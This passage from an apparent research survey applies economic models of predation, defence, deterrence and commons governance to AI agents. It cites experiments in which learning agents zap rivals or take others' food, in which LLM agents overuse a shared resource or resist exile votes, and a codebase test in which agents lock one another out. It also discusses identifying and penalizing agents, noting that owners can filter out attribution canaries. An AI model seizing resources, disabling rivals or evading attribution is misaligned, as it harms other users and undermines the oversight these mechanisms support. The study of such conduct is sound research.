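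The lower rows show that when weapons are very effective, owners keep only an eighth of their own wealth but end up better off than owners with complete security at θ = 0.5. This happens because walls are nearly useless and a few weapons are enough, so both agents spend little and mostly swap possessions. Grossman and Kim likewise describe the relation between security and welfare as complex. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) extends political scientist James Fearon's model of two states with no authority above them, and also concludes that a larger offensive advantage can improve outcomes under certain conditions.

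This is a poor argument for better weapons because the table assumes the grain has already been harvested. Someone who expected to keep an eighth of a harvest would plant very little, and the lost grain could easily outweigh the savings on walls. The top row is a much safer basis for conclusions, since defence there takes few resources and people have good reason to produce.

Defence can slow growth even when it is complete and takes few resources. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) follows a family of owners over generations. At first they tolerate some predation. Later their property becomes so insecure that they do better by fortifying it fully. The property is then safe, but the family builds up productive capital more slowly than earlier generations did, because the fortifications take resources that it could have invested.

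Predators may also intercept goods that people trade. In the model in *Trade and Security, I* (Anderson and Marcouiller, 1997), people choose to be producers or predators. Self-defence can eliminate predation, and does so in two thirds of the equilibria with trade. But people trade only within a narrow range of the security parameters. Outside that range there are no predators either, because without trade people have nothing to defend.

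### Rich owners and poor neighbours

So far a rival has given up one unit of income for each unit of weapons. A rival who could earn only w by producing gives up w instead, and the owner then needs a wall of (1 − d)θK/w. In the first example, a rival who could earn half a unit raises the necessary wall from 40 to 80. A wall of 80 would take more than half the owner's wealth, so the owner builds a wall of 31 and loses more than a third of the grain.

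Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, apply this reasoning to a whole society. A fraction u of the people are poor, and each rich person can produce r times as much as a poor one. Anyone may live by producing or by preying on producers. The rich first decide together how much everyone will spend on guarding, and they choose enough to prevent all predation when

u/(1 − u) ≥ [c/(1 − c)] × (r − 1).

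Here c combines the effectiveness of predators with the burden of guarding against them. With c = 0.5 and r = 1.5, the rich stop all predation if at least a third of the population is poor. With r = 2, they do so only if at least half is poor. A wider productivity gap makes the poor harder to deter because honest work offers them less. When the poor are few, the rich lose too little to them for guarding to be worthwhile.

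The formula implies that greater equality can reduce security. With r = 2, if the poor fall from 55 to 45 percent of the population, the rich cut back on guarding and all the remaining poor turn to predation. Grossman and Kim also find that, in a society with high average skill, an unequal distribution with tolerated predation maximizes everyone's consumption, including that of the poor. The unskilled would have produced little, and letting them steal frees resources that would have gone to guarding. Grossman and Kim add that this result is less likely if predation also destroys goods, as most theft and all arson do.

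A poor enough agent may stop producing altogether. *Predation and production* (Grossman and Kim, 1996) mentions the Vikings and the Mongols, who seem to have lived purely by predation at some stages of their histories.

### Attackers with something to lose

The grain thief in the example risks only his weapons, but a state that attacks its neighbour and loses may also lose the land it already holds. *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes* (Grossman 2004) shows that, when two equal states might divide a territory or fight over it, this added risk means that protecting peace takes far fewer resources.

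Suppose the territory is worth 100. If the states fight, each spends 25 and comes out 25 ahead on average, as in the earlier contest for an outside prize. Now suppose they split the territory and promise not to attack, a unit of fortifications is half as effective as a unit of attacking army, and counterattacks are weak. Because an attacker also puts its own half at risk, about 17 units of fortifications each are enough to make the promises credible, and each state ends up with 33. To make arming for an attack pointless whatever the attacker has at stake, each state would need more than 200 units, twice the value of the territory.

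A border needs no fortifications if a unit spent on a counterattack is at least 41 percent as effective as a unit spent on the attack, because the prospect of a counterattack is then enough to hold both sides to their promises. If counterattacks are less effective than that, and fortifications are less than about 34 percent as effective as an attack, fortifying the border would cost more than the war it prevents.

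These figures assume that the states are equally strong, that the land divides easily, that whoever wins keeps it for good and that forts never go out of date. Grossman relaxes such assumptions to explain why some disputes end in war even when both sides know all the facts. The figures also leave out the destruction caused by war, which would favour peace. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* includes this destruction in a model of two agents who dispute part of their joint output. The agents may keep an entirely unarmed peace, depending on how destructive war would be, how much of their output is secure and how equal they are at the start.

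### When anarchy holds and when it breaks down

In a 1995 article, *Anarchy and its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer asked the less demanding question of what keeps an anarchic order going. He defined anarchy as a system in which people seize and defend resources with no regulation from above. His agents have no purely defensive option, so they always do some fighting, but they may still settle into a stable division of resources, much as animals hold territories.

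His first condition for stable anarchy is that fighting must not be too decisive. Groups use resources to fight and gain resources by winning, so an early lead can grow. Suppose one group holds 10 percent more land than another and both devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting. With decisiveness m = 0.5, the lead shrinks to about 5 percent after one round and 2 percent after the next. With m = 1.5, it grows to 15 percent and then 24 percent, and eventually one group has everything. Anarchy is therefore stable only when m is below 1.

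The other condition is that everyone must have enough left to live on. In the steady state, two equal groups each spend the fraction m/(2 − m) of their resources on fighting. That is a third when m = 0.5 and 82 percent when m = 0.9, so an order can be stable and still leave its members close to starvation. With more claimants, each holds less land and spends a larger fraction of its resources on fighting. When either condition fails, Hirshleifer expects anarchy to give way to formless disorder or to organized rule, such as a hierarchy under the strongest.

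These conditions are hard to check without estimates of m, but they suggest that anarchy would be difficult to sustain in software. One lockout can decide the whole contest, as in Anthropic's codebase experiment, whereas an army that wins one valley still has to take the next.

### Two experiments with learning agents

Researchers have seen owners emerge among artificial agents that were given no concept of property. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), by Julien Pérolat and colleagues at DeepMind, describes agents that learned by trial and error to gather apples in a small grid world. Apples grew back faster when other apples remained nearby, and did not grow back once a patch was bare. Each agent could also fire a beam that temporarily removed another agent from play.

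At first the agents were so bad at gathering that the apples survived. As they improved, they stripped the patches bare. Later they learned to use the beam on one another, which left fewer of them gathering at any moment, and the apples recovered. On maps where a patch had a single entrance, some agents learned to keep the rest out and harvest the patch without exhausting it, which increased inequality.

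Exclusion worked here as it would in the fishery model, by reducing the number of users. But the agents' beam was a weapon, so the outcome resembles Hirshleifer's armed anarchy more than the peace that defensive fortifications maintain in Grossman and Kim's model. The single entrance mattered because agents could easily guard a whole patch from one spot.

Anthropologists use the term "tolerated theft" for cases where an owner lets others take food because he would lose more by defending it than by giving it up. A hunter with more meat than he can eat may be in this position. In 2023, Jack Garbus and Jordan Pollack reported something similar in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their foraging agents learned to trade by dropping one kind of food and picking up another. They learned to avoid being cheated by their trading partners,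 but third parties sometimes took the food. The agents also came to leave food for others to take. Keeping others off it took time and movement that they could spend on foraging. They were not giving way to threats, because the environment had no means of fighting or punishing.

Both experiments used small networks trained from scratch on one task, over many repetitions. An LLM agent has already learned habits from human writing and may meet a given rival only once, so it may behave differently.

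### Protection that sends the thief next door

All the models above include only a wall's effects on its owner and one rival. When there are many owners, a wall also affects the neighbours. In a 1992 article, *The Social Efficiency of Private Decisions to Enforce Property Rights*, David de Meza and J. R. Gould showed that owners who decide separately whether to enforce their rights may enforce them too much or too little, because each ignores the effect on the others.

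Suppose a burglar will rob one of ten identical houses of goods worth 100. Without alarms, each household expects to lose 10. A visible alarm costs 8 and sends the burglar to a house without one. The first household to buy one gains, and the other nine then expect to lose about 11 each, which gives them more reason to buy. Once all ten have alarms, the burglar chooses at random again. Each household now loses 18 on average, counting the alarm, and none will remove its alarm because the burglar would then certainly choose that house.

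This race depends on the alarms being visible. Chowdhury and Topolyan report a similar 2020 result by Bose and Konrad: defenders compete to avoid being the weakest target when attackers can observe defences, but not otherwise. So although a wall must be visible to keep the peace, as found earlier, its visibility may also send an attacker to someone else.

*The State's Enforcement Monopoly and the Private Protection of Property* (Grechenig and Kolmar, 2014) presents a simple model in which restricting private enforcement benefits the property owner, even though public protection has no economies of scale.

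Hidden protection can make neighbours safer too. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's 1998 article *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* examines Lojack, a radio transmitter concealed in a car that leads police to it after a theft. Nothing on the outside of the car reveals the device, so thieves have to treat every car as a risk. When the share of cars with Lojack rose by one percentage point, car theft in large cities fell by about 20 percent. Other crimes hardly changed, which suggests that thieves did not switch to them.

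So few devices could produce a 20 percent fall because a traced car can lead police to a workshop that strips dozens of others. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an additional Lojack in a high-crime area brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of the benefit, so too few people bought one. Lojack is only partly self-protection, because the owner pays for the transmitter but the police follow the signal, recover the car and arrest the thief.

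## An outside enforcer who punishes taking

The police officers who follow a Lojack signal provide third-party enforcement, the protection of claims by someone other than the owner or the taker, such as a state, a court or a platform that runs a market. An enforcer can guard property, as owners do, but can also punish people who take it. Deterrence here means discouraging an act through the expected penalty for it.

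### What an enforcer adds

A single enforcer can replace many private defences. In the earlier example of ten houses and one burglar, each household lost 18 on average once they all had alarms. Suppose a guard for the whole street costs 40 and keeps the burglar away. Each household then pays 4 and loses nothing else. But no household would hire the guard alone, since it expects to lose only 10 without one, and each would rather let the neighbours pay. Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, find the same problem in a model where property rights depend on contributions to shared protection. Nobody contributes in equilibrium, but a king who taxes everyone can end the conflict completely.

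Punishment can also protect more goods than a wall. A wall has to be in place before the attack and surround everything it protects, while a single threat of punishment applies to all the goods in a town. If the threat deters people from taking, nobody has to carry it out.

An enforcer can also make promises believable. In the basic contest model with R = 100, an agent that breaks a promise of peace gains about 100, because it takes the whole pool of 200 instead of half. If an enforcer penalizes any taking, and the penalty averages more than 100, breaking the promise leaves an agent worse off. Each agent knows this about the other, so both can put everything into production. Mortgages depend on similar confidence. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that lenders need to believe that neither the law nor its enforcement will change during the life of the loan.

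### When taking pays

The standard account of how large a penalty has to be comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974). Gary Becker, an economist, treated crime as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from using the same time and resources in another way. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, taking pays only while

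gain > q × F,

where the gain is measured against the best lawful alternative, q is the chance of punishment and F is the penalty.

Suppose a thief gains 100 from a theft and has a one in ten chance of being punished. A penalty of 800 gives an expected loss of 80, so he still expects to gain from the theft. A penalty of 1,200 would deter him. If he also has to return the loot when caught, any penalty above 900 is enough.

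The condition seems to favor catching very few offenders and imposing ruinous fines on them, because catching people requires police officers and judges, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker derived this result for offenders who are indifferent to risk or dislike it. He thought it might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with low conviction rates. But he noted that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme, in which case a higher F lowers q. Fines are also limited by what the offender owns.

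### Fines in the contest model

In the contest model, an expected fine f per unit of effort spent on taking works like the earlier charge t. With no security and no bonus for producing, the earlier formula becomes

g = mR / (1 + m + 2f).

With R = 100 and m = 1, each agent spends 50 on taking when there is no fine, 25 when f = 1 and 10 when f = 4. Output per agent rises from 50 to 75 and then to 90.

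Whether the agents are better off depends on what happens to the fines. Each agent pays 25 when f = 1 and 40 when f = 4. If the enforcer destroys the money or spends it on something the agents do not value, each agent has 50 left in both cases, the same as with no enforcer. This tie occurs only when m = 1. With m = 0.5 and f = 1, each agent has 71 left, compared with 67 without an enforcer. If the enforcer pays each agent's fine to the other, they keep the full 75 or 90. Returning part of an agent's own fine would weaken the deterrent. For example, if the enforcer split all the fines evenly, each agent would get half of its own back, and a fine of 1 would reduce taking only to 33.

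Prison is worse than a fine whose proceeds are destroyed, because it harms the offender and also requires guards and buildings. Suppose each unit of punishment costs everyone else another half unit. With f = 1, each agent is left with 37.5, which is less than with no enforcement.

These losses arise because the agents keep taking and paying fines. If the threat of a fine stops all taking, nobody pays, so where the fines would go doesn't matter. As with partial security, a fine per unit of effort reduces taking but doesn't end it in the ratio form, while in Hirshleifer's difference form, with the same numbers as before, a fine of half a unit is enough to end it.

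### Certainty and severity

Before a taker is punished, someone has to detect the taking, report it, prove who did it and impose the sanction, so the chance of punishment is the product of the chances of these steps. If each of the first three succeeds half the time and the last succeeds four times in five, the chance of punishment is only one in ten. According to Becker's figures for the United States in 1960, which he warned contain large errors, courts convicted someone for about 13 percent of known burglaries and sent someone to an adult prison for only about 2 percent.

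In Becker's condition, doubling q has the same effect as doubling F. Research on people suggests that the effects differ in practice. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment, a conclusion he restates in his later chapter *Deterrence*.

The evidence on severity comes mainly from changes in sentencing. In Florida, penalties rise sharply at 18, when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts, but David Lee and Justin McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that age. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among these people than in a similar group with only one such conviction. They calculated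 that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little.

The evidence on the certainty of punishment comes mostly from policing. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible patrols, rose less. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. An experiment there roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen trouble spots, and crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent. Seven of nine evaluations of such programmes found significant reductions in crime, with no sign that much of it had moved to the surrounding streets. Patrols therefore seem to displace less crime than the visible burglar alarms in the earlier example.

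The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". This slightly overstates the case, because being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. In one randomized trial, a credible threat of a short jail term persuaded many people to pay overdue court fines. An arrest can also lead to the loss of a job or the respect of friends, whatever the court decides. An AI agent may have no comparable losses, so being caught may not deter it in this way.

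A second reason for caution is that much of the evidence for outside enforcement supports guarding more than punishment after the fact. Nagin thinks the police deter crime mainly as sentinels, by being present where someone might otherwise commit an offence. He found little strong evidence that arresting more offenders afterwards deters others.

### Why the best level leaves some taking

Guards, inspectors and courts use resources that could have gone into production. According to Becker, American governments spent over $4 billion on police, courts and prisons in 1965, while private spending on alarms, guards and similar protection was about $2 billion. Skaperdas and Vaidya report that California budgeted $14.75 billion for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65 percent of what it spent on higher education.

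Becker therefore asked how many offences a society should allow. His answer is the number that minimizes the sum of the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. He measured the harm from theft by the value of the stolen goods, reasoning that competing thieves would put time and equipment worth about that much into stealing them. In a later lecture, Becker said he should have added what potential victims spend on protecting themselves.

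The contest model gives a simple version of this calculation. Let m = 1, and suppose the enforcer returns all fines in the way described above. Each unit of expected fine requires k units of enforcement per agent, which the enforcer collects as a fixed tax. An agent then has R − g − kf left. Substituting g = R/(2 + 2f) and finding the maximum gives

f = √(R/2k) − 1.

With R = 100 and k = 2, the best fine is 4:

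| Expected fine f | Taking, per agent | Enforcement, per agent | Left for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 2 | 73 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 9 | 5 | 18 | 77 |

Raising the fine from 4 to 9 would reduce taking by 5 units but use 10 more units of enforcement. If enforcement requires more resources, the best policy allows more taking. With k = 12.5, for example, the best fine is 1, and each agent still puts 25 units into taking.

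Another of Becker's reasons for allowing some offences is that the offender may gain more than the victim loses, as when a hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a storm. A fine equal to the harm plus the cost of enforcement would not deter such offences. This reason doesn't apply in the contest model, where taking never adds to the total. The model also assumes that enforcers never punish the wrong party. If they sometimes do, heavier penalties do more harm, and the best fine is probably lower.

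### When producers are better off with a king

So far the enforcer has worked for the agents. Grossman (2002), in *Make us a king*, asks when producers would do better under a king who taxes them heavily for his own purposes than under anarchy. The title comes from the First Book of Samuel, in which the people of Israel ask for a king and Samuel warns them of such taxes.

Everyone in his model starts with the same resources, say 100 units, and chooses to produce or to prey on producers. A producer spends h units on guarding for each unit spent on production. With r predators per producer, he keeps the share

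h / (h + θr)

of his output, where θ is the effectiveness of predation. Under anarchy, each producer takes the number of predators as given and chooses h = √(θr). A predator's income is θ/h times a producer's, so people switch between the two until h = θ, which means that r = θ too. Everyone then consumes 100/(1 + θ)².

A state can order all producers to guard slightly more than this. Predation then yields less than production, so everyone produces, and each person consumes about 100/(1 + θ). No producer would do this alone, because one person's guarding hardly affects how many others choose to prey.

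A king who cares only about his own consumption also stops all predation, because predators pay no taxes. But his taxes make honest work less attractive, so he has to order much more guarding than a state that serves the producers. The table shows the results of Grossman's formulas for three values of θ.

| Effectiveness of predation θ | People who prey under anarchy | Producer's consumption under anarchy | Under a state that serves producers | Under a self-serving king |
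|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 64 | 80 | 17 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 50 | 12 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 | 20 | 5 |

The self-serving king becomes a better choice than anarchy when θ is above about 3. At that level, anarchy would turn three quarters of the population into predators and leave people with very little. The king also has to leave producers enough that they do not become predators themselves, which limits his taxes more when predation is effective.

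That is a demanding condition. Grossman notes that real rulers face further limits, since people can work less, hide income or depose them, and these limits would make a king acceptable sooner. But his model also leaves out wars between states, which would make a king less attractive. The king in his model relies on compulsory guarding rather than punishment, although Grossman says that punishment could be added and would make predation less appealing. Competition between rulers does not necessarily help either. Konrad and Skaperdas find that rival lords can use up everything that shared protection saves.

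### What an enforcer of AI agents needs

To punish an AI agent, an enforcer must be able to recognize it as the same agent as before and tell which acts were its own. The agent or its owner must also have something to lose that the enforcer can take. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) surveys technical systems that could meet these needs.

A lasting identity is hard to establish because anyone can copy or restart a program. Banning an agent from a market has almost no effect if its owner can bring it back a minute later under a new name. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs, which would identify each running copy of an agent and connect it to any sub-agents it creates. They also propose "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. This would make it harder for one person to pose as many. In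 a case they cite, someone took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and using fake accounts to stream it. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and reveal it only when needed, though the record could leak, and less anonymity can put whistleblowers at risk.

Attributing an act to an agent is a separate problem. Login tokens show what an agent did on one service but do not follow it to another, and several users may share an internet address. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a distinctive word or idea, called a canary, in material that the agent processes. The company providing the agent then searches its records for the canary. This method does not require every agent to register beforehand. Searches detected simple word canaries almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. Canaries based on meaning survive paraphrasing, and an owner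 who filters them out also makes the agent worse at its task.

No provider's records cover an agent that someone runs on their own computer. Chan and colleagues suggest that other agents could report incidents involving such an agent, but agents could also flood the system with false reports. Detection also doesn't deter theft if no punishment follows. In the Emergence World towns, nobody acted on reports of crime, so the expected penalty for theft was zero.

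An AI agent is not a legal person and normally has no property that a court could seize. Researchers have begun to test whether LLM agents respond to sanctions against themselves. Penalizing the owner can work even if the agent does not respond to sanctions, as long as the owner can choose a better model, give it clearer instructions or supervise it more closely.

The surest way to collect a penalty is to hold the money in advance. Chan and colleagues include escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until certain conditions are met, among the devices that can enforce agreements between agents. A platform could use it to require a deposit from every owner. By Becker's condition, the deposit needed to deter a theft worth 100 is more than 1,000 if the chance of punishment is one in ten, but only about 111 if it is nine in ten. Good records could raise the chance of punishment enough for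 small deposits to work, whereas large deposits would keep out honest owners with little money. A smart contract, a program that makes payments automatically when set conditions are met, could collect the penalty without a court, but only if it has reliable digital evidence of what happened.

An enforcer may also be able to reverse the act, as banks do with fraudulent payments. Chan and colleagues call this a rollback. It compensates the victim, but it is a weak deterrent by itself, because a taker who only has to return the loot when caught still profits from every theft that goes unnoticed. Easy rollbacks may also make owners less careful, so Chan and colleagues suggest charging for them through insurance premiums or deductibles.

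How much of this is feasible depends on who governs the system in which the agents meet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish systems that one organization governs, systems that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organization can keep its own logs and shut down any of its agents. A shared platform can require identification and a deposit for entry. In an open environment, nobody can require these of everyone, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

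## Rules that the users make and keep themselves

People may respect one another's claims even where no authority can demand a deposit or punish a thief. *Spontaneous Order*, by the economist Robert Sugden (1989), begins with a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast that had an unwritten rule that, after a storm, the first person to reach a stretch of shore after high tide could take the driftwood there. Sugden treats such rules as conventions, which people follow because they expect others to do the same, and concludes that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it" (quoted in Crawford, 2022).

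### Why a latecomer gives way

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) used game theory to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. The same reasoning applies to two villagers who want a pile of driftwood worth 20 to each of them. If both fight, each is equally likely to get the wood or suffer an injury valued at −60, so each loses 20 on average. If both yield, they share the wood. If only one fights, he takes it all.

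A third strategy, which biologists call "bourgeois", is to fight for what one holds and yield when the other person got there first. The table gives the average payoff of each row's strategy against each column's, assuming each villager arrives first half the time.

| | Against "always fight" | Against "always yield" | Against "bourgeois" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fight | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Always yield | 0 | 10 | 5 |
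| Bourgeois | −10 | 15 | 10 |

Once everyone is bourgeois, only the last column matters. A villager who always fights averages 0, one who always yields averages 5, and one who respects possession averages 10. So nobody gains by breaking the convention, and nobody gets hurt. If the villagers ignored who came first, each would fight a third of the time and average only 6.7.

The opposite rule, under which the holder always gives way, is just as stable in this table. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), a set of lecture notes, repeats John Maynard Smith's example of a social spider that seems to follow it. But holders often have more to lose than latecomers. Maynard Smith and Parker show that a population which at first ignores such differences will then move towards the rule that favours the side with more at stake. They also show that fights return when the two sides are unsure who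 has which role.

The convention fails if the prize is worth more than the loser of a fight forfeits through injury. If the wood were worth 80, a latecomer who fought the holder would gain 10 on average, and yielding would gain him nothing. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that respect for owners can itself make the convention fail. Suppose that 50 of the 60 units a loser forfeits are his prospects of finding wood elsewhere. If every stretch of shore has a permanent owner, he has no such prospects. He then forfeits only 10 by losing a fight, so fighting for a prize of 20 gains him 5 on average.

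Grafen called this the desperado effect. It arises when holdings last a long time, nobody can do without one, and few are vacant. A rule that favours the old over the young avoids it, because the young will be old one day. So does the driftwood rule, because the next storm gives everyone a new chance. The agents in Anthropic's codebase experiment were closer to desperados. Each had one task and one server to do it on, so an agent that gave way failed completely.

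### When a resource is worth dividing

Driftwood had a rule of possession, but many resources are open to all. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) argued that property rights emerge when the gain from making users bear the effects of their actions exceeds the cost of creating and guarding the rights. Demsetz's *The Emergence of Property Rights* applies this to the Montagnais, a people of Quebec. Jesuit accounts from the 1630s and 1640s contain no evidence of private hunting land. The fur trade then raised the value of furs and the scale of hunting, so each hunter's catch harmed the others more. Families came to hold their own hunting grounds.

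In the earlier fishery model, four users who ignore one another's losses make 64 percent of the profit that a single owner would make. If that owner would make 100, the four could gain at most 36 by dividing the resource, which would not justify boundaries that cost 50. If trade triples the value of the catch net of costs, the possible gain is 108, and the boundaries are worth having. Boundaries also help only if the animals stay within them. Forest animals such as beaver stay within a small area, so a family that spares some of them can catch their young later, but herds on the open plains wander off to other hunters.

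Demsetz's theory explains when a group would gain from property rights, but not who will do the work of creating them or who will get the land. A family may prefer to let its neighbours mark the boundaries, or to claim more than its share.

### Promises between users who meet again

Users who expect to meet again can hold one another to an agreement. In the basic contest model with R = 100, two peaceful agents get 100 each per round. An agent that breaks the peace gets about 200 once. If the other agent then goes back to fighting for good, both get 50 per round from then on. Let δ be the value of the next round relative to this one, which also reflects the chance that there will be a next round. Keeping the peace pays when

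100/(1 − δ) ≥ 200 + 50δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. An agent that cares little about the future, or expects to leave soon, will cheat.

Endless retaliation is a poor response to a mistake, and a patient partner can be deterred without it. If δ = 0.9, three rounds of fighting reduce the cheat's payoff by about 122 in present value, more than the 100 it gained by cheating. After that, both can go back to producing.

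With only two agents, the victim has a strong reason to respond to cheating. In a larger group, whoever confronts a cheat does so for everyone's benefit. Suppose one of ten farmers takes extra water, and the other nine lose 40 in total, or about 4.4 each. A farmer who confronts him loses 10. The nine together would gain from the confrontation, but any farmer who acted alone would be worse off. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because punishing rule-breakers is itself a public good that benefits even those who don't contribute to it. Penalizing farmers who fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, since somebody has to impose that penalty too.

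### What long-lasting commons share

Many communities have managed shared resources for generations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and drew eight design principles from them. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lasting institutions tend to follow these principles and failed ones tend to violate them.

A group first needs to set clear boundaries by defining the resource, who may take from it or contribute to it, and on what conditions (*Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, 2026). Otherwise outsiders can take whatever the members save. Members also need to monitor the resource and one another's use of it. When someone is caught breaking a rule, other users or officials who answer to them can impose a penalty that depends on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

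This combination reduces the second-order problem but does not solve it in general. Where farmers take irrigation water in turns, for example, the next farmer is already waiting at the channel and can see whether the one before him stops on time. Watching takes him almost no effort, and he gains directly from stopping any cheating. A small first penalty is also easier to impose than expulsion, and it does less harm if the accusation is wrong.

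The remaining principles are that rules should suit local conditions, the people affected should help make them, people should have an accessible way to resolve disputes, higher authorities should recognize the group's right to organize, and large systems should be governed in layers.

These cases and the possession convention are the strongest argument for managing without an outside ruler. Users are present, know local conditions and lose directly when others cheat, so they can often enforce a rule with fewer resources than a distant state would need. But Ostrom's principles describe a pattern among the cases and do not prove that adopting them would save a failing commons. Self-government also needs recognition from a higher authority, so it often depends on a ruler who chooses not to interfere.

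### From talk to written laws

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLM agents could govern a commons by talking. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of one model shared a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to that limit, so each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The agents chose their catches privately, then saw and discussed everyone's. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, used the same mathematics.

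The resource collapsed within the year in 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario. These models are long out of date, so that result is weak evidence about current agents. The comparisons within the study are more useful. Among the better models, groups that could not talk overused the resource 22 percent more than groups that could. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took too much made the resource last four months longer on average. When a greedy newcomer joined four agents that were already showing restraint, it took a large catch at first but cut back after the others discussed it. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (2025) largely reproduced the original results, including the advantage of larger models.

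GovSim's agents could punish one another only with words. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, a version in which agents write laws as short Python programs. These laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or exile a member. The software tests each proposal and shows the voters a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority then runs automatically in every later round.

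Each agent needed seven units of fish per round for twelve rounds, so a group of five needed 35 per round. Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every condition. The last two columns show the share of runs that reached the end without any agent starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
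| Fatal | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful and gave no clear advantage otherwise. Even the gain with plentiful fish is uncertain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5 percent of the time in a single comparison, but about 21 percent of the time after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. A run could count as a success even if the group had exiled some members, as long as none starved.

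The software enforces every law, so no agent has to catch or confront another that breaks one. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can agree on good rules, but it doesn't test whether they would enforce those rules on one another.

On the fatal lake, the obstacle was getting the agents to agree. Without savings from elsewhere, some of them had to leave or starve. Across the three lakes, laws whose preview named the agent to be exiled made up 17 percent of proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed, compared with 35 percent of catch limits. On the fatal lake, only 6 percent of the agents that such a law would remove voted for it. This resembles the desperado effect, in that agents with everything to lose under a rule have no reason to accept it. But even among the agents that would have stayed, only 18 percent voted for these laws.

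The agents accepted exile in some cases. Rehm asked agents to vote on different versions of one law from a run. They approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named an agent that would have to leave at once, and 55 percent when the removal would come in a later round and the preview showed nobody leaving. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they had not overlooked it.

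### Choosing a leader

A group can also choose someone to propose its rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. In each cycle, candidates with different attitudes towards the group proposed a policy, and the other agents voted. Only the winner saw the true catch figures, which it reported to the group. Every agent still chose its own catch, so the winner's policy was not binding.

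Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more than leaderless ones and survived 128.6 percent longer. Part of this gain may have arisen because many candidates were instructed to care about the group, while the leaderless groups had only neutral agents.

Groups also did well under a good leader they had not elected. Among groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, those with a permanent leader who valued the group's welfare survived 5.8 of 6 cycles on average, compared with 4.5 for those with elected leaders and 1.9 for those with no leader. Groups whose permanent leader wanted to outdo the others averaged 1.1. Elections seem to help by protecting a group from being stuck with such a leader, since competitive candidates frequently received no votes.

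### What separate files cost

The agents in Anthropic's game-building swarms worked in separate files. This looks like a possession convention, in which whoever starts a file keeps it, but the agents may only have been avoiding conflicting changes. Anthropic did not test whether an agent would defend its files or give way to a file's first author.

A game's parts depend on one another, and an agent that never touches other agents' files cannot fix a mismatch between the parts. The Sonnet 5 agents shared code and still merged it, so agents can avoid conflict without exclusive files. Telling the agents to form specialized teams or take assignments from a "CEO" made little difference to the results. Every swarm produced a bad game, so the experiment cannot show how much sharing code improves a game.

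A search for security flaws gives a better idea of how many tokens this approach uses. Anthropic had a swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum examine 15 open-source projects, and compared it with independent agents that were each assigned a section of code. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the swarm's finds were outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Inside those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

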